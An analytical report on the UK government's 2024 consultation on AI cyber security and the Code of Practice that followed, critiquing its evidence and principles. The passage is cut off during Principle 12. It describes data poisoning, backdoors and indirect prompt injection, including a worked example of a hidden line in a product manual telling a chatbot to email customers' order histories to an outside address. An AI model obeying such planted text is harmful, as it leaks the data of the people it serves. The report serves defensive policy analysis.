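# The UK's 2024 call for views on the cyber security of AI and the Code of Practice that followed

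## What the government proposed in 2024, on what evidence, and who answered

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) held a public consultation, the Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI, from 15 May to 9 August 2024. DSIT had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, to draft a voluntary code of 12 principles for protecting AI systems against attack. It asked companies, experts and the public 28 questions about the draft and received 123 responses. In January 2025 DSIT issued a revised Code of Practice, which had 13 principles, and a command paper that explained the changes. The standards body ETSI then turned the Code into a technical specification in April 2025 and a European Standard in December 2025.

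### Why AI needs security rules of its own

An AI system is software, so most ways of breaking into software work on it too, such as stolen passwords, unpatched servers and careless cloud settings. But while a reviewer can read the code of an ordinary program, a machine-learning model takes its behaviour from training data and stores it as millions or billions of numbers that nobody can read as rules. Someone who tampers with the data can therefore change the model's behaviour without touching the code, and someone who can only query the finished model may still learn things about the data. NCSC's *AI and cyber security* describes weaknesses of this kind as novel.

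Data poisoning means planting malicious data in a training set to change how the resulting model behaves. *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), a risk assessment DSIT commissioned, includes the early case of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations on Twitter. In March 2016, users of the message board 4chan organised to feed Tay abuse. It began to produce abuse itself, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day.

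Indirect prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an AI system will read, so that it follows them. A language model receives its user's request and the web page it is summarising as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably marks which parts are instructions. In 2023 Kai Greshake of Saarland University and his colleagues showed that a malicious page left open in the browser could make Microsoft's Bing Chat try to coax personal data out of the user, even if the user asked nothing about the page.

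Two further attacks reveal information about the training data. In model inversion, an attacker reconstructs that data from a model's outputs. For example, an attacker could use a face-recognition system to recreate a likeness of someone whose photographs it was trained on. In membership inference, an attacker determines whether a particular record was in the training set. If a hospital trained a model only on the records of patients with HIV, confirming that a man's record was among them would reveal his diagnosis.

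DSIT's contractors differed on how new the security problems of AI are. In the risk assessment, the consultancy Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University warned that traditional practices may not be enough. They listed 32 vulnerabilities across the life of an AI system and attributed 11 to AI alone, 6 to ordinary software and 15 to both. The sorting is loose, since it puts insider threats, which every employer faces, under AI alone. Peter Garraghan, a Lancaster professor who also heads the AI security company Mindgard, reviewed the available advice for DSIT in *Cyber Security for AI Recommendations* (2024). He agreed that many reported attacks used new techniques, but thought the literature too inclined to treat AI security as a separate activity, when many of the attacks and remedies would be familiar to any security professional. The Code partly supports his view, since much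 of it applies known practices, such as access control, patching and logging, to training data, model weights and prompts, which older rules were not written to cover.

### A voluntary code first, then a global standard

DSIT planned to finish a voluntary code, then submit it to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) as the basis of a global standard on baseline security for AI. In its consultation paper, *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, the department argued that many organisations adopting AI did not know what security to expect from developers. With a common text, buyers would know what to ask for, testing firms would have something to test against, and suppliers could compete on security.

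The draft Code was based on *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the NCSC published with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in November 2023 and which agencies from 18 countries endorsed. At least seven of the Code's 12 principles copied their titles word for word from the guidelines, including "Secure your supply chain" and "Model the threats to your system". The principles followed the life cycle of a system, with four on design, five on development, one on deployment and two on maintenance. DSIT added duties, set out in numbered provisions under each principle. Most provisions specified who had to act and how strong the expectation was.

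For the second of these, DSIT used the vocabulary of standards bodies. The Code is voluntary, so "shall" marks a requirement only for those who claim to follow it, while "should" marks a recommendation. For instance, Developers and System Operators "shall" create an incident management plan, while under the draft their evaluations "should" involve red teaming, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would.

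The draft divided people and organisations into four groups:

- Developers create an AI model or system.
- System Operators deploy one in their own infrastructure or for a client.
- Data controllers, as the draft called them, control permissions for the data that a system uses and look after its integrity.
- End-users are the employees and consumers who use the system. They had no duties under the draft; DSIT named them so that the other three groups would have duties towards them.

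The draft did not always distinguish these groups clearly. Its definitions made a company that builds a model and deploys it in-house both a Developer and a System Operator, but its table of examples classed an organisation that creates an AI system for in-house use as a Developer only. The draft did not cover firms that only resell models, without developing or deploying them, though DSIT's codes on software and on cyber governance did.

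DSIT's proposals covered every kind of AI, including the most advanced models, at every stage from design to maintenance, but dealt only with the security of AI against attack. DSIT left the harm that AI may do, whether through bias, unsafe advice or use by criminals, to other parts of government. Many respondents still wanted the Code to include ethics and safety, and DSIT rejected those suggestions as out of scope.

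### The commissioned research

On the day the consultation opened, DSIT also published the research behind it as *Research on the cyber security of AI* (2024). The argument relied on four studies: a business survey, the risk assessment, Garraghan's review and a map of the academic field.

For DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024), the company IFF Research interviewed 350 businesses by telephone in January and February 2024, 50 in each of seven groups of sectors. All were using AI or considering it. Of the 239 already using AI, 47% had no security practices specifically for it and 13% were unsure. In its consultation paper, DSIT printed the 47% next to the figure of 350, without saying that it applied only to the 239 firms already using AI. IFF Research also asked all 350 whether they expected particular security features in AI companies' products; 39% said no and 33% did not know.

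DSIT drew more from these figures than they support. IFF called 10,924 businesses to get its 350 interviews, a response rate of 3%, or 16% among calls with a definite outcome. It deliberately over-represented medium and large firms, did not weight the results, and warned that they do not represent British business as a whole. A firm without AI-specific practices may also still have decent general security. Nine in ten of the firms interviewed had at least one governance arrangement for cyber risk, and 10% of the firms with no AI-specific practices in place or planned said their general ones covered AI. AI users named ChatGPT more often than any other product, at 38%, and it is not obvious what separate security practices a small firm needs when it uses ChatGPT to draft letters.

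The "yes" answers were no more reliable. Of the 150 firms that had or intended to have AI-specific practices, 29% could not say what these were, and 27% mentioned "firewalls for AI". For the question about suppliers, interviewers offered no list of features and wrote down whatever respondents said, according to the questionnaire in DSIT's technical report, *AI cyber security survey* (2024). A "no" may therefore mean only that the respondent could not think of any features during the telephone call.

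One question in the survey was about actual attacks. IFF asked it of the few dozen firms that had outsourced the development of their AI. Of these, 4% reported a breach through it, and another 11% had found a vulnerability without suffering a breach. A sample this small provides almost no evidence about the rate of attacks.

For cases, DSIT relied on the risk assessment, which describes 22 attacks (its summary gives 23). Most were demonstrations by researchers, lone enthusiasts or companies' own red teams. Judging by the descriptions, real attackers were behind five:

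- the abuse of Tay;
- a flood of mutated ransomware samples on the malware-sharing site VirusTotal;
- a malicious package that slipped into a pre-release version of PyTorch, a widely used AI toolkit, because it had the same name as a genuine component;
- a fraud in California, where one man put on wigs, matched his selfies to forged driving licences and drew at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefit;
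- a fraud in China, where two people fooled the facial recognition of a Shanghai tax office in a scheme worth $77 million.

The two frauds caused large losses, so the threat was real. But the PyTorch attack used an ordinary trick with package names that could have hit software without AI. The assessors conceded that the scarcity of real cases limited their conclusions. They had hoped interviews would make up for this, but only 7 of the 17 organisations they invited took part, and only one of those, a global bank, had deployed its own AI system.

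Garraghan's review bears most directly on whether a code would work, because it looked at remedies. He extracted 45 distinct recommendations from 67 sources. DSIT used his mapping to list supporting publications under nearly every principle of the draft code. Principle 10, on communication with end-users, had none, and Principle 11, on updates, had one. Garraghan found that the main frameworks overlapped heavily and in several instances cited each other, so agreement among the sources was weaker than it looked. He also examined 23 reported attacks and proofs of concept, fewer than 30% of which were actual incidents. Only 7% of the reports had a countermeasure that anyone had tested for effectiveness, 40% had no countermeasure at all, and the rest offered suggestions that were borrowed from academic work or had no support. Garraghan runs an AI security company and expected demand for its kind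 of product to grow, although his assessment of the evidence was unfavourable to the industry. He left out the documents of standards bodies because many were unfinished or behind paywalls, an omission that matters for the second half of DSIT's plan.

The fourth study, Queen's University Belfast's *Study of research and guidance on the cyber security of AI*, mapped who writes about the subject. Of the 415 sources it analysed in full, 28% came from industry, and most of the research came from universities. These figures help show how little practitioners had published, but they don't measure how often attacks succeed.

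DSIT could therefore show that AI systems have weaknesses at every stage, that people can exploit them, and that many of the firms IFF reached had given them little thought, but it could not show that a code would reduce attacks. None of the four studies compared organisations that follow such measures with those that do not, and none measured how often attacks happen, so they provided no starting figure for measuring a later fall. DSIT nonetheless wrote that baseline requirements "will help reduce the number of cyber attacks". The claim is reasonable because many of the measures are routine elsewhere in computing, but it rests on expert judgement. DSIT promised to monitor the Code's uptake and effectiveness.

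### The questionnaire and the people who filled it in

Six of the 28 questions asked respondents about themselves. Question 7 asked about the two-part plan, Question 8 about the roles and Question 9 about the level of detail. Twelve more covered the principles one by one, and the last seven asked about missing provisions, costs, other policies, further risks and anything else respondents wanted to add. Most questions offered a choice of yes, no or don't know, with a box for comments.

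DSIT opened the consultation under Rishi Sunak's Conservative government and first expected it to end in July. Labour won the general election on 4 July 2024, five weeks before the consultation eventually closed. The new Secretary of State, Peter Kyle, kept his predecessors' plan and signed the foreword to DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025).

Organisations sent 68% of the 123 responses. Among the individuals, 44% were security or IT professionals and 20% were academics. Of the 72 respondents who said where their organisation had its headquarters, 54% named the UK, 26% North America, 11% Asia and 7% the rest of Europe. Many responses came from trade and membership bodies, mostly British and American, each of which answered for many members. Two responses came from other parts of the UK government.

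The 123 respondents were people and organisations who knew of the consultation and chose to reply, so the percentages apply only to them. A trade body with hundreds of members counted the same as a single academic. DSIT asked organisations whether they develop AI, only use it or sell cyber security, but did not publish a breakdown of the answers by these groups. Readers therefore cannot tell whether firms that would have to implement the proposals supported them as strongly as those that would sell help with implementation.

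| Question | Yes | No | Don't know | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7. Do you agree with the two-part plan? | 80% | 11% | 9% | 116 |
| 8. Do you agree with the roles? | 62% | 29% | 8% | 109 |
| 9. Is there enough detail to improve security? | 45% | 32% | 23% | 107 |

The 80% is a clear result among those who replied, and support for the individual principles was even higher. But Question 7 combined a voluntary code, a global standard and the choice of ETSI in a single yes-or-no question. Respondents who liked the code but preferred another standards body could not show this in their yes-or-no answer, and several respondents used the comments to ask for work in other bodies. DSIT replied that ETSI gives industry a key role, publishes its standards free of charge and usually works fast.

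DSIT misdescribed its own figures on Question 9. It wrote that "a majority indicated that there was sufficient detail", but only 45% had. The share answering yes rises to 58% if the "don't know" answers are excluded, but DSIT did not say it had excluded them. The comments weaken the claim further. Almost everyone who answered yes left a comment, and their most common request was for more detail, as it was among those who answered no.

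### Changes to the roles, and a guide in place of sub-provisions

Respondents objected most concretely to the term "data controller". In UK data protection law, a controller is whoever decides why and how to process personal data, and controllers have legal duties. The draft Code used the term for anyone in charge of permissions and integrity for any data, personal or not, so a company could have been a controller under the Code but not under the law, or the reverse. After consulting the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, DSIT renamed the role Data Custodian and extended it to cover those who set policies for using data as well as those who manage it.

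It also widened the definition of "Developer" to include those who adapt an existing model, a common way to create open-source AI, and brought the definition of end-users closer to that of the US standards agency NIST. DSIT's final *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* has a new passage explaining that one organisation may hold several roles at once.

Respondents had pointed out that AI systems affect people who never use them. A loan applicant rejected by a bank's model, for example, is not an end-user of that model. In its remaining change to the roles, DSIT therefore added a fifth group, "affected entities", but it worded the definition wrongly. The definition covers individuals and technologies that are "not directly affected by AI systems" or by decisions based on their output, which, read literally, excludes the loan applicant. DSIT presumably meant people who do not use the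 system directly but are affected by it. The mistake has some practical importance because Developers and System Operators now have duties to support affected entities after a security incident, and the definition determines who can expect that support.

Respondents asked for more detail throughout the consultation, and DSIT provided most of it outside the Code. It declined to add sub-provisions, saying that it did not want to be prescriptive and that respondents supported the existing level of detail (the 45% cited earlier), though it eventually added a few, including one on helping employees to report security risks. Practical advice went into a companion document, the *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which DSIT commissioned from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the technology firm Kainos. Officials from DSIT and the NCSC reviewed each version.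 DSIT intended the Guide mainly for small and medium-sized companies without AI security specialists. Because the Guide was written in response to the consultation, the people who had asked for it saw the draft Code in 2024 without the explanations that now accompany it.

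## Requirements for staff, design, assets and infrastructure

In the consultation, DSIT asked whether each draft principle belonged in the Code. For the first six, the answers were:

| Principle | Yes | No | Don't know | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Staff awareness | 90% | 5% | 6% | 107 |
| 2. Secure design | 85% | 9% | 6% | 108 |
| 3. Threats and risks | 84% | 9% | 7% | 106 |
| 4. User interactions (later human responsibility) | 84% | 8% | 8% | 106 |
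| 5. Assets | 88% | 7% | 6% | 104 |
| 6. Infrastructure | 87% | 6% | 7% | 102 |

These figures measure support for the draft principles. On Principles 1 to 4, the most common comment was a request for more provisions. In the final Code, DSIT presents the percentages as support for "each principle in the Code", but respondents had not seen the final wording, and by then DSIT had replaced most of Principle 4.

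### Principle 1: staff awareness

Principle 1 requires organisations to include AI in their cyber security training, tailor the training to each role and teach developers secure coding for AI. Without such training, employees who know the usual security rules may still paste confidential records into a chatbot, and programmers may not realise that a chatbot they build can follow instructions hidden in a web page. For a company with a chatbot, Sotiropoulos suggests that engineers learn about AI-specific vulnerabilities, security chiefs about governance and incident response, and risk officers about threat modelling.

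The draft required a review of the material at least every six months. DSIT removed all fixed periods to make the provisions less prescriptive, so the Code requires only regular reviews. Sotiropoulos takes "regularly" to mean anything from continuously to once a year, depending on the risk. A yearly review is slow for this subject, since the NCSC endorsed new advice on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) in both May and August 2026.

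DSIT relaxed the timetable but widened the audience. Under the draft, Developers "should" send their staff updates on new threats, whereas under the Code, organisations "shall" require all staff to stay aware of the latest ones. Read literally, this includes staff who never use AI, such as warehouse workers, and it is hard to see how an auditor could check compliance. The duty to tailor training is more practical, and later advice supports it. *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them*, from the chartered accountants' institute ICAEW, recommends role-based training with AI scenarios that staff may meet in their daily work.

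### Principle 2: secure design

Early design decisions determine how much an attacker can gain later. Under Principle 2, Developers and System Operators must document why they want an AI system, what security risks it brings and how they will reduce them. Something simpler may be enough, and Sotiropoulos notes that a task-specific algorithm may suit plain summarisation better than a large language model. The draft applied this provision only to System Operators, and DSIT added Developers after feedback.

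It also added the Code's broadest duty, which a few respondents had proposed. Systems must "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". The Code does not define "withstand". If it means that attacks must fail, no current language model can comply, for reasons shown in the chatbot example below. If it means that the system must limit the damage, the provision does not specify how much damage is acceptable.

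Developers and System Operators must also assess the risks of any external component. DSIT made this provision by merging two from the draft, one on external libraries and one on external APIs, the interfaces through which programs use each other's services. The draft provision on APIs required controls on the data that a company sends to an outside service, such as asking users to log in and confirm before they send anything sensitive. DSIT dropped that requirement in the merger, which affects every firm that passes its customers' questions to an outside model provider. The firm must still investigate the provider, but it only "should" ensure that the provider follows the Code. Sotiropoulos suggests asking for evidence. If the provider has none, a small firm can read the published documentation and record what it finds.

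The most useful requirement in Principle 2 is that an AI system connected to other systems or data may have only the access its function requires, and that someone must assess the risk of that access. Sotiropoulos advises companies to list every connection with its permissions and ask a security specialist what harm the system could do with them, including by using the connections in the wrong order. The requirement's weakness is that the company decides what the function is, so a company that wants an assistant to read all its email and make payments can truthfully say that the assistant needs access to both.

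### Principle 3: threats and remaining risk

Threat modelling means working out who might attack a system, how, and with what result. The Code requires Developers and System Operators to do this, and to do it again whenever they add or change a setting. It recommends, but does not require, that they cover attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference. The draft had required Developers to write down attackers' motives and likely routes, and it mentioned "indirect attacks" through data that later reaches the model. DSIT moved this provision to the Implementation Guide, again to avoid being prescriptive.

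Developers must also manage the risk of functions that a system does not need. For example, a company may use a model that accepts text, sound and images for a chatbot that needs only text. An attacker could try to manipulate the chatbot through an image, a type of input the company never thought to test. Sotiropoulos advises blocking the unused functions, though the Code does not go that far.

When Developers cannot resolve a threat, they must tell System Operators, who must tell End-users. An operator can use the warning to add safeguards, but a shopper talking to a chatbot can do much less with it. The detailed description that the Code recommends could also help attackers, and the Code has no guidance on weighing that risk against the need to inform End-users.

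Some risk will always remain, and the Code states that it will be higher in AI systems. System Operators must apply controls, but they may weigh the cost against their own tolerance for risk, even where customers would bear part of the loss. When DSIT explained this part, it mistakenly wrote that the provision on continuous monitoring had become a "shall". In the Code it published, that provision is still a "should", and the provision on applying controls became compulsory instead.

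### Principle 4: from output safeguards to human oversight

This principle changed more than any other. The draft, titled "Ensure decisions on user interactions are informed by AI-specific risks", dealt with a model's inputs and outputs, but the final version is about human responsibility.

| Draft provision | Draft strength | In the final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on outputs through non-AI components and processes | shall | Removed |
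| Check that the system has the controls the data controller specified | shall | 4.4, should |
| Consider limits on access rates and on resources per input | should | Access limits are an example in 6.2; resource limits removed |
| Tell end-users about prohibited uses | should | 4.5, should |
| Tell end-users about limitations and failure modes | should | Covered by 10.2.1, shall |
| Controls against attacks through an API | shall | 6.2, shall |

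The Code replaces the output safeguards with a recommendation that designers make human oversight possible and outputs easy to assess. The only remaining requirement ("shall") in Principle 4 applies only to companies that rely on human oversight to control a risk. They must build technical measures to support that oversight.

DSIT explained that some respondents had misread the draft and that others found it too burdensome. These are good reasons for a clearer title and a shorter list, but they do not explain why DSIT removed the requirement for non-AI safeguards. The draft had offered trained human oversight as one way to meet that requirement, and DSIT kept this option.

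Human oversight may also be a poor substitute. Sotiropoulos warns against interfaces that condition people to click "approve" and suggests testing how accurately reviewers decide. Even a careful reviewer who sees only a summary cannot tell whether hidden text in the original has distorted it.

### Principle 5: assets

Attackers may steal a model or its data, or alter them without anyone noticing. The draft required organisations to know where their assets were, while the Code requires a comprehensive inventory of those assets and the connections between them. For a chatbot, Sotiropoulos would list each customised version, its datasets, software libraries and APIs, and the components that retrieve documents. Organisations must also control versions, authenticate their assets and protect sensitive data from unauthorised access.

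DSIT added a provision on training data and model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. Where weights or data could be confidential, Developers must use "proportionate protections". This requirement covers both a law firm's small model and the most advanced models, and sets no minimum for either. Sotiropoulos is more specific, saying that companies that sell access to large language models should keep their weights in isolated storage.

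End-users had no duties under the draft, but in the final Code DSIT named them among those who "shall" protect sensitive data. This gives consumers a duty, which is odd because hardly any of them will read the Code.

DSIT made a more consequential change to recovery. The draft required System Operators to be able to restore a system to a "known good state", meaning a version from before the attack, but the Code says only that they "should" be able to. DSIT cited feedback without saying what it was. Sotiropoulos does describe a real difficulty. A model that learns continuously may have no clearly clean version, and a company that discovers poisoned training data may have to train a new model. But these problems hardly apply to a chatbot built on someone else's model, because the company running the chatbot can back up its prompts, documents and settings. DSIT could have kept the requirement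 for systems like that and made an exception for the rest.

### Principle 6: infrastructure

Principle 6 covers the servers, interfaces and pipelines around a model. Its first provision is weaker than in the draft, perhaps by accident. The draft required Developers and System Operators to "adopt appropriate access controls". The Code requires them to evaluate their access control frameworks and "identify appropriate measures". DSIT said it had shortened the text to focus on AI. However, a company would satisfy the new wording if it identified appropriate measures but didn't adopt them. The duty to protect sensitive data under Principle 5 partly makes up for this.

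Developers who offer an API to outsiders must defend the system against attacks made through the API. The Code's example is a limit on how fast users can query the model, which slows attempts to copy the model from its answers or to poison a model that learns from use. Such limits cannot protect a model that anyone can download, and Sotiropoulos marks them "not applicable" in his open-access example.

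Developers must also separate the environments where they build and tune models, and keep non-public training data inside them. The draft gave System Operators and data controllers separation duties too. DSIT merged three provisions to avoid repetition, and the merged provision applies only to Developers.

Developers and System Operators must publish a policy that tells outsiders how to report vulnerabilities. Sotiropoulos suggests that a small organisation give a contact address and promise a reply within 48 hours, but the Code sets no time limit for replies or repairs. The Code adds a recovery plan to the draft's incident plan, and organisations must test and maintain both. This fits poorly with Principle 5, which does not require an operator to be able to restore a clean version.

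DSIT also added a recommendation that cloud contracts support these requirements. In one of Sotiropoulos's examples, a chatbot's developers leave a model provider that refuses terms on encryption and retraining, which works only if another provider accepts those terms.

### A hidden instruction in a product manual

The Implementation Guide illustrates nearly every provision with a chatbot built on an outside provider's language model. In one version, the chatbot helps a small retailer's customers track orders. Suppose the retailer also sells goods for other firms, and the chatbot can read their product manuals, look up orders and send emails. A dishonest seller adds a line to a coffee machine's manual, in white text on a white page, telling the chatbot to email the customer's order history to an outside address. When a customer asks how to clean the machine, the chatbot opens the manual and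 reads the hidden instruction.

The retailer cannot rely on the model to ignore that line. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, compared the problem with an older attack in which people type database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop that attack by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. A language model has no such separation. David C concluded that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated", and that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

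The Code therefore has to be judged mainly by how well it limits the damage. The retailer is both Developer and System Operator because it created and runs the chatbot. Its model provider must warn it of threats the provider cannot resolve. Sotiropoulos uses this attack as his example of such a threat and suggests that operators check and review PDFs. The retailer then decides how seriously to take the warning. Sotiropoulos rates indirect prompt injection as a high risk for a recruitment chatbot and a low risk for one that summarises internal documents. The low rating is safe only if outsiders cannot get text into those documents.

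Principle 5 requires checks and sanitisation of data and inputs "when designing the model", and Sotiropoulos extends this to the messages a running chatbot receives. The operator chooses the method. Software could strip text that a human reader cannot see, but the seller could print the instruction in ordinary type on page 60. David C warns against filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword the instruction endlessly.

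Limiting the chatbot's permissions helps most. If the chatbot can open only the current customer's orders and send email only to that customer's registered address, the attack fails even though the model follows the hidden line. But if the retailer also wants the chatbot to write to sellers about complaints, the retailer can justify granting the permission the attacker needs. David C cites a stricter rule, not required by the Code, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges, so the chatbot could no longer open a customer's orders once it had read the manual.

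The Code does not require human approval either. Sotiropoulos distinguishes an override, which lets staff cancel an order or appointment afterwards, from manual release, where they approve an action first. An override cannot recall a sent email. He reserves manual release for features with high legal or reputational risk, so its use here would depend on how the retailer rates its email function. The draft's requirement for non-AI safeguards, which DSIT later removed, pointed to a cheaper solution, an ordinary program that rejects any address not on the customer's account. Writing ten months after the removal, David C recommends safeguards of this kind, which do not depend on the model's judgement, ahead of attempts to keep malicious text out.

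The retailer's incident plan should help it contain the problem after the attack. Sotiropoulos suggests temporarily switching off automated replies and using prewritten messages instead, which would protect later customers but could not recall the email. Limiting the rate of queries would not have helped, because the seller needed only one manual.

### Whether the Code should have named the attack

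The Code's introduction lists indirect prompt injection among the reasons why AI needs its own security rules, but neither the provisions nor the glossary mention it. A company could therefore build its threat model around the three attacks that Principle 3 gives as examples and never consider hidden instructions.

But those three are only examples. The duty to withstand adversarial attacks also applies, since the glossary defines them as manipulation through "specially crafted inputs". David C aligned his advice with ETSI's specification, the Code's successor, and easily fitted it under headings such as awareness, secure design and monitoring. Companies could not have met a provision that required them to prevent the attack. Naming the attack would have helped firms that read the Code without the Guide, but the loss of the non-AI safeguards seems the more serious gap. A better provision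 would have used David C's starting point, which is to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model controls and design for the worst that could follow.

This matters more as companies give models more tools. The Record reported that attackers had used prompt injection to steal secrets through GitHub's Copilot, a programming assistant. In May 2026 the NCSC and agencies from four other countries published the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which tells organisations to consider lower-risk alternatives for repetitive work, including dropping tasks of little value. According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, the guidance also advises organisations to use agents mainly for low-risk tasks and not to give them unrestricted access to sensitive data. The Code's rule on permissions supports the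 advice on access, but no provision restricts agents to low-risk work.

The NCSC published interim advice on agentic AI in August. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, reported that the advice included human oversight, tight access controls and sandboxing (running an agent in a closed environment where it can do little harm). Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, also listed monitoring and the ability to halt an agent quickly. The Code requires limited permissions and recommends oversight, but its rule on separate environments covers only development and tuning. It does not require sandboxing an agent in use or building a way to stop one.

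## Requirements for suppliers, records, testing, updates and disposal

Respondents backed the other six draft principles about as strongly as the first six:

| Principle | Yes | No | Don't know | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7. Supply chain | 83% | 8% | 9% | 106 |
| 8. Documentation | 87% | 6% | 7% | 102 |
| 9. Testing | 88% | 7% | 6% | 104 |
| 10. Communication with users | 87% | 7% | 6% | 101 |
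| 11. Updates | 89% | 5% | 6% | 101 |
| 12. Monitoring | 87% | 7% | 6% | 102 |

Principle 7 had the lowest support of the twelve proposed principles, and a few respondents found it too burdensome. Respondents could not comment on Principle 13 because DSIT added it after the consultation.

### Principle 7: suppliers

Many companies that use AI get their model from someone else, along with any faults it has. A model file from a public website may contain malicious code that runs when someone loads it. The model may also have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains the attacker's chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase.

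Developers and System Operators must follow secure software supply chain processes. A common process is to keep a software bill of materials, a list of every component in a program, so that a firm can quickly check whether a newly discovered flaw affects it. Sotiropoulos notes that these lists cover software libraries but not models or datasets, and that equivalents for AI are still emerging.

System Operators may use a poorly documented or poorly secured model, but they must justify the choice in writing and share the document with End-users. They and the Developers must also assess the risk and add controls. The draft required Developers to justify the choice. Under the Code, a Developer who builds a product on an undocumented model and leaves others to run it no longer has to do so. The Code also sets no standard for a good justification. The example it gives is that no other supplier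 existed, but in one of Sotiropoulos's examples a company picks an undocumented model because it raises fewer false alarms, which helps to sell the product.

When DSIT merged two provisions here, it left out the draft's recommendation to obtain well-documented components from verified suppliers. It also removed a recommendation to have an alternative ready for mission-critical systems, and gave no reason.

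A new provision requires Developers and System Operators to re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use. This is useful because a provider's tests may not cover the buyer's purpose. However, Sotiropoulos would let a company with a chatbot consult the provider's evaluations instead of running its own, which is less than the Code's wording requires. System Operators must also tell End-users before they update a model. Sotiropoulos suggests at least a month's notice, which suits a planned upgrade but is too long to wait when the update fixes a known security hole.

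### Principle 8: records

The Code acknowledges that Developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. The draft required Developers to validate public training data and recommended that data controllers monitor its sources for changes. The Code instead requires Developers to document how they obtained public data, where it came from and how the model uses it. In its response, DSIT discusses this change under Principle 7 and numbers the new provisions 7.3 and 7.3.1, but they are 8.2 and 8.2.1 in the published Code. Provisions 7.4 and 7.5 in the response are 7.3 and 7.4 in the Code.

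The new requirement to keep a record is easier to meet, since nobody can vouch for billions of web pages, and Principle 5 still requires some checks on data. But a record cannot prevent an attack. It helps only after somebody has reported one, and only if it is precise enough. The Code says developers "should" note the web address and the date and time of collection, but does not require them to.

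The time matters because the content at an address can change. LAION-400M, a dataset for training image models, is a list of image addresses, and anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can replace the images there. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attacker could poison 0.01% of the dataset this way for about $60. An address and a time do not show what a page contained, so a careful developer would also keep a copy.

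The Code requires Developers to release cryptographic hashes for any model components they make available to others, whereas the draft only listed "hashes or signatures" among the things that documentation should include. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, for instance, reduces a file of any size to 64 characters. If someone changes a single number in a model's weights, the file's hash changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. A customer can therefore check a downloaded model by calculating its hash and comparing it with the one the developer published.

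An attacker who can replace a model on a website may also be able to replace the hash beside it, so it makes sense to publish the hash in several places, as Sotiropoulos suggests. A digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, would give better protection, but the Code no longer mentions signatures. Hashes also cannot reveal that a model was poisoned before its developer calculated the hash, because the customer's file will still match.

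Developers must keep an audit trail of a system's design and maintenance plans, but they only "should" share it with System Operators. DSIT explained that sharing could be complicated for some of them. As a result, an operator that hears of a poisoned website may have no way to check whether its model was trained on it. Developers also "should" log changes to system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a model. Changing one sentence in a prompt can disable a safeguard without changing the model or its hash, so this log seems at least as important as the hashes, which are compulsory.

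### Principle 9: testing

Developers must assess the security of every model, application and system before release, and System Operators must test again before deployment. The Code sets no pass mark for these tests, so a company could comply even if its system did badly.

The draft recommended "red teaming or other adversarial testing". Some respondents thought the testing provisions were too detailed, and DSIT removed this one, partly because there is no internationally agreed framework for red teaming. That reason is weak, because the provision was only a recommendation and left the choice of method open. Sotiropoulos still suggests red teaming for large language models and testing a fraud detector with transactions designed to evade it. Such tests are useful because attackers look for unusual inputs, while an ordinary accuracy test shows how a system handles typical ones.

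The Code still recommends independent testers rather than requiring them, but it drops the draft's qualification "where possible". It also newly recommends checking that outputs do not let users reconstruct private parts of the model or its training data. Sotiropoulos suggests that a fraud detector show a risk category instead of an exact score, because exact scores would help a criminal work out which details the model uses.

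### Principle 10: users

System Operators must tell End-users how the system will use and store their data, including whether employees may read it or the company may train models on it. They must also explain the system's limits and likely failures. DSIT raised the second duty from "should" to "shall" and moved it from Developers to System Operators, who are usually closer to the users. The Code omits the draft's requirement that Developers state which aspects of security are the users' responsibility.

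The final Code also drops the draft's most practical right for users, which would have required developers to tell them about additional AI functions and let them opt out. DSIT replaced this with a duty to inform users of security updates, because the original would have been difficult to implement for open-source models. That is true for developers whose models other people run on their own computers, but a company that runs an online service can easily let users turn new functions off. New functions can also give attackers new ways in, so a customer who accepted an assistant that summarises documents may not want it to start reading email.

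### Principle 11: updates

Developers must provide security updates "where possible" and have contingency plans for when it is not. The requirement allows for exceptions because repairing a model may require further training, which can alter its behaviour elsewhere, whereas a programmer can often repair ordinary software by changing a few lines. In one of Sotiropoulos's examples, a company cannot upgrade the platform that runs an old fraud model, so it isolates the model from critical systems and watches for intruders.

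In such cases, the draft required Developers to alert the wider community, particularly customers and other Developers. A company can now comply by having a private plan, without telling other users of the same model about the problem. The Code also sets no minimum period for updates, so a buyer cannot tell from a supplier's compliance how long support will last.

The Code recommends that Developers treat a major update as a new version and repeat the security tests, but it does not define "major". The recommendation is also somewhat inconsistent with Principle 9, which already requires Developers to test everything they release.

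### Principle 12: monitoring

The draft recommended that System Operators log all inputs and outputs, but the Code requires them to log system and user actions. DSIT called this a slight amendment to clear up confusion about "inputs and outputs" and did not mention the change from "should" to "shall".

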